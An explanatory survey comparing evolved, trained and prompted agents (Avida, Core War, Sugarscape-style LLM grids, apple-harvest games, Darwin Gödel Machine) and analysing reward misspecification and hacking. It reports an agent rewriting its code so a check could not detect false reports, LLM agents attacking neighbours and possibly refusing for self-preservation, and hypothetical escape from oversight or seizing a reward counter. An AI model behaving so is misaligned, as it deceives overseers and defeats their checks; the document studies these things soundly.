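Zaman and colleagues made the success of each host strategy in Avida depend on evolving parasites. Hosts obtained the same resource by performing any of Avida's nine standard logic operations and gained nothing extra for a harder one. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one operation, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. All hosts and parasites started with NOT, one of the two simplest operations.

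EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Hosts with parasites also performed more complex operations on average. Hosts without parasites became slightly more complex by chance, since they could not become simpler than NOT and still feed themselves.

A host can escape its parasites by switching to another operation, but this alone does not explain the rise in complexity, because the first new operation was nearly always NAND, which is as simple as NOT. Hosts and parasites might have alternated between the two indefinitely, but individual parasites came to perform four or five operations, while most hosts performed one. A host that returned to an abandoned operation could therefore still be infected. The only safe operations were those that no earlier host had used, and these were harder.

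Zaman and colleagues tested this account by changing the parasites in several ways.

| Parasites in the run | Complexity of the hosts |
|---|---|
| **None** | Lowest |
| **One selected mutant at a time** | No different from runs without parasites |
| **A fixed mixture from the middle of an earlier run** | Higher than without parasites |
| **A changing mixture replayed from an earlier run** | Higher than without parasites |
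| **Evolving along with the hosts** | Highest |

In the second row, the researchers picked one resistant host, then one parasite that could infect it, and so on for 50 rounds. This removed the diversity of parasites, so a host could return to an old operation without danger.

The results with replayed parasites are harder to interpret because hosts drove the parasites to extinction in 30 of the 50 populations, compared with 12 when parasites could respond. Many of these hosts therefore faced no parasites for part of the run. The fixed mixtures are a cleaner comparison because they died out in only 3 of 49 populations, and hosts still ended up less complex than with coevolving parasites.

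Evolving with parasites also changed what mutations did to a host. Mutations that switched a host from one operation to another, without changing how many it performed, were more than ten times as common as in hosts that evolved without parasites. Selection had led these populations to genomes in which a single mutation often changes behaviour, whereas selection for robustness favours genomes in which mutations have little effect.

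The designers of this experiment did not reward complexity, but they did supply the nine operations and the rule that the operation which feeds a host also exposes it to infection. The parasites then moved the hosts to a new level of complexity, where they seem to have settled. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts and parasites that performed EQU, complexity fell at first, then levelled off at about the value that populations starting from NOT had reached. Removing the parasites halfway through a run also reduced complexity, although it stayed above that of hosts that had never had parasites, so the parasites have to remain for their full effect to last.

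### Environments that change

A changing environment can make an established strategy fail. When Yaeger moved PolyWorld's food around, for example, staying in one place would have failed. But change does not remove every cause of persistence. Clune and colleagues periodically changed which functions Avida rewarded, and in some runs also penalised organisms for performing functions that were no longer rewarded. They varied how often these changes occurred, but mutation rates still evolved to levels well below the optimum.

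The replayed parasites also changed the environment, but they raised complexity less than parasites that could respond. A preset schedule of changes may harm every strategy equally, or reward organisms that can wait for the old conditions to return, whereas a coevolving parasite does the most harm to whichever hosts are currently common. A schedule also requires the designer to choose what changes and how fast, while with parasites the designer sets only the initial rules.

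### Rewarding whatever is new

In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a more direct way out, called novelty search, in which an organism reproduces because its behaviour differs from earlier behaviour, however well or badly it performs. The program keeps an archive of earlier behaviours, describes each as a list of numbers, and scores a new one by its average distance from the *k* nearest entries. This helps populations cross fitness valleys, because an intermediate step that does worse at a task still has offspring if its behaviour is new.

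*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole worlds. Each world is a Petri Dish neural cellular automaton, a grid on which several small neural networks compete for territory. Each network controls how its cells attack, defend and change, and it learns continuously to occupy more of the grid. Such worlds often freeze, dissolve into noise or end with one network occupying the whole grid.

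Berdica and colleagues ran 30 worlds side by side for 500 rounds of 12 learning steps. Every five rounds, they replaced the lowest-scoring quarter of worlds with altered copies of worlds from the top quarter. Each copy continued from its parent's current grid and trained networks. Part of a world's score was its novelty relative to an archive, based on statistics such as how much territory each network held and how often cells changed owner. The other part was how different its images looked from those of the other worlds, measured with DINOv2, a neural network for analysing pictures.

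The new settings produced travelling waves, rotating spirals and clusters that ejected smaller groups of cells to settle elsewhere, whereas the original settings had produced noise. When Berdica and colleagues chose settings at random with the same computing budget, they got some regular cycles. In worlds with seven networks, several continued to coexist in almost every frame. A world split 95 to 5 between two networks would have counted as coexistence, but the actual mixture was much more even, at about 82% of the maximum possible diversity.

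It is less certain that the worlds kept producing anything new. The archive has a fixed capacity and drops its oldest entries, so a behaviour can count as novel again once its record is gone. The average score fell at first and then rose steadily in three runs of each kind, which shows that the worlds were becoming more different from one another and from the archive. Berdica and colleagues also report measures of diversity and complexity only for their own method, and use pictures to compare it with the original and random settings.

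This remedy depends heavily on the designer's idea of what is interesting. Novelty search needs no goal, but someone must decide which differences count. The territorial statistics, for example, ignore endless variations in the exact position of a cell, which would be new only in a trivial sense. Berdica and colleagues acknowledge that DINOv2 may favour patterns that resemble natural images, because it was trained on them. The choice between worlds now follows human taste, although the networks within each world still compete only for territory.

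### Fighting all previous champions

The 1984 game Core War can keep up the pressure between rivals with a simpler score. Players write short programs called warriors, which share one circular memory and win by making each other crash. Unlike Tierra's organisms, warriors can overwrite each other's code. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify the warriors. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for the idea that organisms must keep adapting just to hold their own against others that are adapting too.

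The score rewards survival and the elimination of rivals. In a battle between *N* warriors over *T* time steps, the warriors still alive at each step split *N*/*T* points equally. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 points and the survivor scores 1.5.

Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors against 294 human-written opponents, one fixed opponent at a time, and got narrow specialists. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of these opponents, but a single evolved warrior did so against only 27.9% on average.

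In the full method, a new warrior must do well against the champions of all previous rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran this 96 times, starting from different human warriors. Over the rounds, champions beat or tied a growing share of 317 human warriors not used in their evolution. One of the best beat or tied about 85% of them. General-purpose programs had replaced the specialists, although nobody had scored them on unfamiliar opponents during evolution.

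The longer list of opponents also reduced cycles in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There were 77% fewer of these cycles with ten earlier champions as opponents than with only the latest one. Such cycles can make a population appear to keep changing while it returns to the same few strategies. Including old champions puts warriors that return to earlier strategies at a disadvantage, much as parasites in Avida did when they could still infect hosts that used abandoned operations.

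But the method slows down. The newest champion is the only opponent in the first round but one of ten in the tenth, so each new champion changes the contest less. As expected, warriors also changed less from round to round. More surprisingly, champions from separate runs became more alike in which opponents they could beat, though their code remained just as varied. This convergence was weak and visible only across many runs, but it suggests that the warriors were approaching another stable state, in which they would be much more capable than specialists.

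The designers' preferences affect the search through the score and through the method of preserving variety. Within each round, the program sorts warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best warrior of each kind. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting and kept only the overall best, performance dropped, especially in later rounds. A weak warrior of an unusual kind can be a step towards a strong one, and without the sorting the program would discard it. The designers needed knowledge of Core War to choose the two measures, but these are much narrower than a judgement about which patterns look interesting.

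Whether cycles are a problem depends on what the designer wants. Kumar and colleagues wanted warriors that could face any opponent, and a cycle makes no progress towards that. Horiguchi and Sayama made cycles possible because they wanted variety. In some of their contests, the winner depended on the pair of patterns instead of on a separate score for each, so a pattern could beat the dominant one and still lose to a third. They varied the share of contests that worked this way and the limit on how far apart competitors could be, running each of 60 combinations 30 times. The number of different patterns was highest when about 40% of contests depended on the pair. When all contests did, no pattern dominated, but the patterns stayed small and simple because a variant that won one contest had no general advantage to pass on.

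## Do the same strategies appear when agents are trained or prompted instead of evolved?

Most of the strategies described so far spread because the organisms that used them left more copies. In reinforcement learning, a program instead adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the rewards it receives. In a prompted agent, an already trained language model chooses actions from a written description of the situation. Idleness, free-riding and over-harvesting have appeared in both kinds of agent, so they do not require selection by reproduction, although strategies that exploit copying itself still need something that copies.

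### Prompted agents in an energy world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models on a 30 by 30 grid based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents competing for sugar. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1 and reproducing uses 150, while a food item provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also send messages, give energy to neighbours, or kill them and take their energy. The prompt describes these rules but does not give agents a goal of surviving, eating or reproducing.

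Single agents of every model foraged. They gathered two to three times as much energy when the prompt gave positions as coordinates as when it showed them on a map made of text characters. Masumori and Ikegami studied unrestricted reproduction only with GPT-4o-mini, to limit the expense. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps, which they take as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But "reproduce" was one of six listed actions, so even an agent that chose at random would have tried it about once every six steps.

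In a longer experiment that allowed sharing and attacks and limited the population to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce and shared little. Where food grew in two rich patches, the GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit.

These agents resemble PolyWorld's sedentary colonies, but selection is unlikely to have caused their behavior, because they all used the same model and instructions. The energy rules gave them little reason to move, because staying put used half as much energy as moving and extra food could no longer produce more offspring. Yet GPT-4o agents kept exploring under the same rules, so the model mattered too.

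Masumori and Ikegami also placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it immediately killed its neighbour. In half of the conditions, the prompt also included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack | With the added sentence | Trials with sharing | With the added sentence |
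|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| **Four other models** | 0% | 0% | 0–17% | 0–50% |

The effect of the added sentence is uncertain. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the sentence and in one with it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's text also contradicts its table about which prompt ended the attacks.

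In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would soon kill them. GPT-4o complied in every trial when the path was safe but in only a third when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. GPT-4o's refusals might reflect self-preservation, but they might also reflect the task itself, since an agent that dies first can't collect the treasure.

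Masumori and Ikegami attribute the survival-oriented behaviour to the human writing the models were trained on. This is plausible, but they did not compare models trained on different texts. Developers also train models to respond in particular ways, which might explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku shared where GPT-4o attacked. The prompt may also have contributed, since it states that killing a neighbour provides energy and shows each agent how many steps it has survived and who its descendants are. Milder words for "kill" gave similar results in preliminary tests, but those prompts still offered attacking as an option.

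### How learning leads to over-harvesting

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), 12 agents learn to collect apples from a shared field. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby. If the agents pick every apple in an area, nothing grows there until the field resets at the end of the episode, which lasts about 1,000 steps.

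Each agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*o*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* after observation *o*. Learning moves this estimate towards

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*o*′, *b*),

where *r* is the reward just received, *o*′ is the next observation, the maximum is over the possible next actions *b*, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In this way, an apple collected now can raise the value of the steps that led to it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment: working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. It takes the place of selection, because actions with higher estimates become more frequent, as variants with more offspring do in an evolving population.

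The estimate counts only the agent's own reward. In an invented example, picking an apple prevents six later apples from growing, which 12 agents would have shared equally. The picker gains one apple and loses half of one, so it ends up half an apple ahead, while the group as a whole loses five. An agent alone in the field would bear the whole loss. Perolat and colleagues found that a lone agent, on a smaller map, did learn to harvest almost as sustainably as possible. The learning method could therefore handle delayed losses when they fell on the agent that caused them.

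The group of 12 did well at first because its members moved at random and left many apples behind. After about 900 episodes, they were so good at finding apples that they stripped the field about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

Harvests began to recover after about 1,500 episodes. Agents learned to fire a beam at competitors, which removed them for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at any time, the apples could grow back. *Gossip Agents* (2026) points out that exclusion, not voluntary restraint, made the harvest sustainable. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one agent, it defended a small territory and collected more than the others. An agent with a territory can later collect most of the apples it leaves there.

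*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) concludes from studies of this kind that self-interested learners deplete a shared resource unless they have a further mechanism such as punishment or reputation.

### Language models in the same worlds

More capable agents might foresee the shortage and hold back. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in teams of five copies. One of the two worlds was a harvest game in which regrowth again depended mostly on the apples left nearby. The agents had to discover some of the rules themselves. They played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules and carried notes from one trial to the next.

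Every team eventually exhausted the apples. All the models outperformed a scripted agent that ate as fast as it could, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did so by a clear margin. The strongest model discussed the conflict between individual and group interests in its notes, so failure to recognise the problem does not explain the result.

In the other world, apples grew only while a shared river was clean enough, and agents earned rewards for collecting apples but not for cleaning. Fewer and fewer agents cleaned. In a team of different models, one cooperative agent kept the apples growing but collected fewer itself, whereas a cooperative agent could not save the orchard in the harvest game. This difference makes sense because one agent's cleaning helps even if nobody else cleans, while others can eat the apples that one agent leaves on a tree. Each model faced only three of the tens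 of millions of possible rule sets in each world, so the results may not hold for the rest.

### Idleness in a team with one reward

Agents can also leave the work to others when they share a single reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, examined ReMA, a system in which one language model solves mathematics problems by playing two roles, a planner that sets the steps and a reasoner that carries them out. The only reward depends on the final answer, and training gives every turn of the conversation the same credit, so a blank reply earns as much as the message that solved the problem. During training, the reasoner increasingly sent blank replies or repeated the planner's words.

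Zhang and colleagues measured a message's influence by hiding it from the model and checking how much the model's next output changed. The reasoner's messages had much less influence after training than before. The system's score on 500 test problems fell only from 75.0% to 74.4%. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

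Part of the cause is that the training formula divides credit by the number of turns. If a conversation earns a credit of 1, each turn receives 1/2 in a two-turn conversation and 1/4 in a four-turn one. Training therefore reinforces short successful conversations more strongly, and early in training, conversations with lazy replies tended to be short. The formula should also penalise short failures more, since a credit of −1 becomes −1/2 per turn in the short conversation and −1/4 in the long one, although Zhang and colleagues say it penalises them less. The bias should therefore depend on how often short conversations succeed. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not end it. When the researchers also gave credit for influence on later messages and let the reasoner discard earlier work and start again, the score rose to 78.4%.

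### Language models that reproduce

Some recent simulations apply selection to language models. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different standing instructions and set them arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units; in the other, errors were free, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using a rewritten copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In a third set of runs, the program chose at random which agents to remove and copy.

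| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors cost money** | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| **Tokens cost money** | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| **Random replacement** | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the second market, an agent that uses 309 tokens per answer loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent that uses 160 tokens loses 60 units a round and lasts until the seventeenth, long enough for its instructions to spread. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". The model made more mistakes when it did not write out its working, so selection for short answers also produced more wrong answers.

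The agents had no memory, no feedback and no information about the payment rules, so they could not have cheated deliberately. Rewriting alone probably did not cause the fall in accuracy, since accuracy tended to rise under random replacement. But the experiment covers only one model and one kind of task.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built tiny language models that take a larger part in their own reproduction. Each model outputs a string of code that, when the simulator runs it, trains a new model to output the same string. Errors in the output act as mutations. In an early experiment, Hintze chose parents in proportion to 1/*C*, where *C* is the amount of computation needed to train the model. A mutant with damaged genes, which barely trained its model, filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died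 out in the next generation.

Hintze then limited every organism to 40 units of computation, which had to cover its own training and 1 unit for each child. The ancestor used 15.6 units for training (*C* = 15.6), so it could have 24 offspring. A mutant that needed no training could have at most 40, and if they were sterile, it would have no further descendants. Under this rule, the share of exact copies among an organism's offspring rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations.

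In another version, organisms passed on their network settings directly, and the code that a model wrote also mutated its offspring. In 12 of 100 populations at the highest mutation rate, the models began writing two extra characters that made the computer ignore the mutation instruction. All offspring were then exact copies, so evolution stopped. In Avida, mutation rates had fallen but stayed above zero. When Hintze prevented exact copies from reproducing, all 80 new populations died out.

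### Agents that rewrite their own code

Training a new large language model for every generation would be far too expensive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, instead evolved the program around a model and kept the model fixed, as in Digital Red Queen. Each coding agent edits its own tools and working methods to produce a child, which the system tests on programming problems. Children that can still edit code join an archive, and the system discards the rest.

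An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In simplified form, an agent with score *s* and *n* children has weight *s*/(1 + *n*). An agent that solves 50% of the problems and has nine children has a weight of 0.05, while one that solves 20% and has none has a weight of 0.2. This gives weak agents a chance to produce better descendants. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on one benchmark, compared with 20% for the first agent, and scores had dropped twice along its line of descent.

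In another run, the model sometimes reported using a tool that it had not used, and agents scored higher if they prevented this. One variant reached a perfect score after two modifications because it had changed its code so that the check could not detect false reports, without fixing the underlying problem. Ofria's organisms in Avida had likewise passed a test without losing the trait it was meant to detect.

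In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the procedure that proposes changes can evolve too, but the tests and the rule for choosing parents were fixed in the main experiments. In one test, agents had to design a reward that would make a simulated robot raise its body as high as possible. Agents from a hand-adjusted version of the older system often designed rewards that made the robot stand tall, much like Krcah's motionless towers. The new agents nearly always designed rewards that made it jump.

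Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). An agent with a high score but poor descendants should therefore have less influence on the search. Hintze's first rule had no such safeguard and selected a fast but sterile mutant.

### Evolved, trained and prompted agents compared

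Over-harvesting has much the same cause in trained and prompted agents, since whoever takes the resource gains immediately while everyone shares the later loss. Idleness has several causes, so a fix for one may not help with the others. PolyWorld's creatures probably stayed together to be near mates, GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped when more energy was of little use to them, and ReMA's reasoner received credit for its partner's work.

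The behaviour of prompted agents is the hardest to explain from the rules of their world alone, because it may come from earlier training. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) notes that language-model agents start out complex, whereas traditional artificial life often starts with simple agents. However, language-model agents' written messages make their interactions easier to follow.

| | Evolved | Trained by reinforcement learning | Prompted |
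|---|---|---|---|
| **What varies** | Genomes, instructions or program code | The settings of the agent's network | Actions and notes, while the model stays fixed |
| **What the process favours** | Variants that leave more copies or that a score picks as parents | Actions that receive more credit for reward | Nothing during the run, though earlier training shaped the model |
| **Time involved** | From 16 generations in Hintze's population to tens of thousands in Avida | About 900 episodes before the apple field collapsed | Up to 1,000 steps in Masumori and Ikegami's grid |
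| **Failures seen** | Staying put, parasitism, fast but sterile copies, defeating a test | Over-harvesting, leaving work to a partner | Staying put, over-harvesting, leaving work to others |

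## Are these cases of a misspecified reward?

Reward misspecification is a gap between what a reward or selection rule favours and what its designer wanted. Krcah's motionless towers are a clear case, since he wanted creatures to jump but scored them on height. Ofria's organisms, which slowed their replication only during his test, fit almost as well. PolyWorld's cannibals fit only if the term also covers the physical rules of a world. Tierra's parasites hardly fit at all, because Ray never saw them as a failure.

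### How two collections classify the cases

Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes into four rough groups. In "misspecified fitness functions", the score rewards something other than what the researcher intended. In "unintended debugging", evolution exploits a bug in the software or hardware. The other two groups contain solutions that went beyond what the researchers expected and solutions that resemble something in nature.

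Several cases of misspecified fitness come from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it. GenProg scores each candidate program by the number of tests it passes. One set of tests for a sorting program checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list. In another project, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then got a perfect score. The deletion gave that candidate little advantage over the others, but the scores no longer measured program quality.

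Ofria's test is in the same group as GenProg, while Sims's twitching swimmers count as unintended debugging. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat both kinds as one problem. They use "task specification" to mean the training environment as well as the reward, so a simulator bug is a mistaken assumption in the specification. On this reading, PolyWorld's energy rule for newborns is part of the specification, just as Krcah's formula for jumping is. Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, accordingly includes the indolent cannibals. It also includes creatures from an evolution game that gained energy by suffocating themselves, until the programmer made this impossible.

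*Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, uses a narrower definition. It calls specification gaming a "somewhat vague category" and counts only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely suboptimal. The suffocating creatures clearly qualify, but the cannibals are a harder case. If they lived on the newborns' free energy, they exploited a faulty rule, but if they stayed together mainly to be near mates, they had only found an unremarkable strategy that worked. Both may have been true, so including them on the list is defensible.

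Neither collection shows how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and some of the 32 are successes. Nobody counted the experiments, and 90 surprises would be a lot in 1,000 experiments but very few in a million. The ordinary literature probably makes failures look rarer than they are, because researchers usually fix a faulty score and publish only the final experiment. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of practitioners, which would at least provide a count of experiments.

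Combining the two collections would not help much, because at least twelve entries on Krakovna's list come from Lehman and colleagues. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a result closer to a rate. Pan and colleagues built imperfect rewards by hand for several environments, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. But Pan and colleagues were looking for the problem, so their result is weak evidence of how often it occurs with rewards designed to avoid it.

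### Selection with or without a score

The case for treating PolyWorld and Krcah's jumpers alike rests on how selection works. In 1970, George Price, who later helped define the evolutionarily stable strategy, published an equation for how the average of any trait *z* changes in one generation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *w* is an individual's number of offspring, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the difference between the offspring's trait and the parent's. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of imperfect inheritance. The equation contains nothing about why some individuals have more offspring than others.

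Suppose two creatures never move and have three offspring each, while two others walk 10 cells a day and have one each. All offspring behave like their parents. The average distance is 5 cells a day in the first generation and 2.5 in the second, when six creatures sit still and two walk. The average would fall just as fast whether the sitters had more offspring because of a badly written score or a faulty energy rule. The repairs are also alike. Krcah rewrote a formula, and Yaeger changed what parents gave to their young.

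The second term matters for bloat. Let *z* be a program's score. Mutation makes Δ*z* negative on average, but less so in programs padded with useless code, so padded lineages can outcompete others even though the padding adds nothing to the score. Lehman and colleagues comment that evolution has its own "agenda" here, separate from the programmer's. Some of the selection is therefore endogenous even when a designer writes the score, and a more accurate score would not remove it.

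### Worlds with no reward to misstate

A simple objection is that a reward can't be misspecified if nobody specified one. Once a PolyWorld population sustained itself, the program contained no number representing what Yaeger wanted. The energy rules described a small physical world, and the free energy for newborns was an error in that description, more like a wrong value for gravity than a badly chosen reward. Yaeger had also built the world to find out what would evolve, and a sedentary colony was one
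 result, though a disappointing one.

The objection is stronger for Tierra. Ray had hoped for an interesting and alien tree of life, according to Lehman and colleagues, and he got a complex ecology. A biologist who built such a world to study parasites would have wanted them to evolve.

Lehman and colleagues also list the parasites under convergence with biology, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. The same group includes bloat, which severely slowed genetic programming and which no programmer wanted, so a case can resemble nature and still be a nuisance. Someone who used Tierra to breed sorting programs would probably have tried to get rid of the parasites.

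The broad reading of "specification" also has a drawback. If it covers every rule of a world, then calling a result a misspecification means only that the designer disliked it. The term is more useful when someone can point to a particular rule that differs from what the designer meant. PolyWorld had such a rule, since Yaeger had not intended births to create an easy supply of energy, but Tierra did not, since Ray deliberately let programs run each other's code.

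### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues offer a stricter test. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, and *J*(*π*) is the total reward that policy *π* earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies *π* and *π*′ for which

*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′).

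If *J*₁ is based on the proxy reward the designer uses and *J*₂ on the true reward, then switching from *π* to *π*′ improves the result under the proxy but worsens it under the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. This makes the proxy and the owner's true reward a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it omits the kitchen but never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms, so the pair is unhackable.

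Small changes in value can matter as much as omissions. A proxy that gives 1 point for every room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, by 2 points to 1, even though the kitchen is worth more, by 3 to 2.5.

To apply the definition to an artificial life simulation, someone has to identify both rewards.

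| | **Possible proxy** | **Possible true reward** | **How well the definition fits** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ofria's test** | Result in the test | Constant replication rates | Well |
| **PolyWorld** | Surviving offspring | Complex animal behaviour | With strain |
| **Tierra** | Surviving copies | A diverse community | Badly |

In Ofria's case, two hypothetical mutants show the reversal that the definition requires. The first replicates 5% faster than its parent everywhere, so it fails the test and the system deletes it. The second halts on the test inputs but replicates twice as fast as its parent everywhere else, so it passes. The test ranks the second mutant higher, but Ofria would have preferred the first because he wanted replication rates to stay constant.

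PolyWorld fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward if behaviours are ranked from simple to complex. While newborn energy was free, a creature that sat still could leave more offspring than one that searched for food, so ranking behaviours by complexity disagreed with ranking them by reproductive success. The rankings still disagreed after Yaeger's repair, when simple creatures such as the edge runners could breed very well. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them assigns every policy the same value. Almost any preference about how creatures should behave will therefore be hackable with respect to reproductive success. PolyWorld meets the definition both before and after the repair, even though the repair largely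 ended the static colonies.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward may not lead to any hacking. They also show that some useful unhackable pairs always exist when the set of policies is finite, as it is for the cleaning robot.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining hacking by its results. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy earns less true reward than some base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. Ofria's organisms still qualify if the base policy is the behaviour of their ancestors, which replicated at the original rate, exactly as he wanted. Whether PolyWorld's cannibals qualify depends on the base policy chosen. Their behaviour was probably no simpler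 than that of the random creatures that began each run, but much simpler than that of the foragers in later runs.

In Tierra, it is hard to choose a true reward that fits the definition. Diversity is a property of a community, so it can't serve as *J*₂ for a single parasite. In Ray's one comparison, more types of host survived with parasites than without, which would mean that the proxy and the true reward agree. If the true reward is useful work instead, the parasite and its host both score zero, so the proxy and the true reward do not conflict under the definition.

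The proxy can also be a problem, because Skalse and colleagues assume a fixed environment, in which each policy has one value. Under frequency-dependent selection, a policy's value changes with the population. In the invented game of stayers and roamers, a stayer averages 1.9 offspring and a roamer 1.2 when 90% of the population stays. When half the population stays, a stayer averages 1.5 and a roamer 2. The proxy therefore gives no ranking of the two strategies unless the population is specified.

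That game also shows that a population can fall short of its designer's goal even when the reward is not misspecified in this sense. If the designer wants each organism to have as many offspring as possible, the proxy and the true reward are the same, so no policy can improve one and harm the other. Yet a population of stayers never reaches the higher number of offspring that roamers would have.

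### What carries over to AI training

In reinforcement learning, somebody usually writes the reward, so the objection about unstated rewards doesn't apply. Skalse and colleagues describe optimisation as a search that produces a series of candidate policies and tends to move towards higher proxy reward. Breeding from the best scorers fits that description as well as training a neural network does. Both methods can reinforce only behaviour that occurs. If an exploit turns up once in a million attempts, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of including it, whether the attempts are births or training episodes. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a specification that has worked so far may fail with a better learner.

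In evolution, a mutation stays in one lineage while rival lineages carry on without it. Training usually adjusts the settings of a single model, and those settings affect its behaviour in many situations, so a habit learned on one task may appear in another where nobody rewarded it. This makes it harder to infer a faulty reward from bad behaviour. DeepMind (2022) describes two hypothetical models that behave identically during training, one of which would later try to escape human oversight. Either could result from a reward that favours only intended behaviour. DeepMind calls the tendency to escape oversight in this case an example of goal misgeneralisation. The shielding effect in Ackley and Littman's simulation is similar, because there too a bad goal does not show in behaviour.

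Another difference is that an evolved exploit can limit its own spread. In Tierra, parasites ran short of hosts as they became common. A model that exploits a flaw in a programming test normally earns the same reward however often it does so, so nothing in training slows the exploit's spread until somebody changes the test. When agents train in a shared world, like those that competed for apples, a strategy's reward again depends on how common it is.

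Unlike a reward signal, reproduction also requires an organism to survive long enough to breed and to have offspring that can breed too. Krakovna's list includes an agent in the video game Road Runner that killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. A score can favor that, but under endogenous fitness an early death usually ends a lineage's gains. A reward is also physically recorded somewhere, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that an advanced system could take over its computer and set the number itself. PolyWorld's creatures had no such number to change once the makeshift score was off. The nearest equivalent would be a simulator error that creates energy.

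How often reward hacking occurs in training is still uncertain. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that, in practice, some care had usually been enough to avoid it. More recently, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports consistent hacking across various openly available models and training settings. But those experiments reproduce an earlier study of reward hacking, so they don't give a rate for ordinary training either.

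### A penalty on written reasoning

A recent episode at Google resembles Ofria's test quite closely. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets researchers look for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too, and gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes there.

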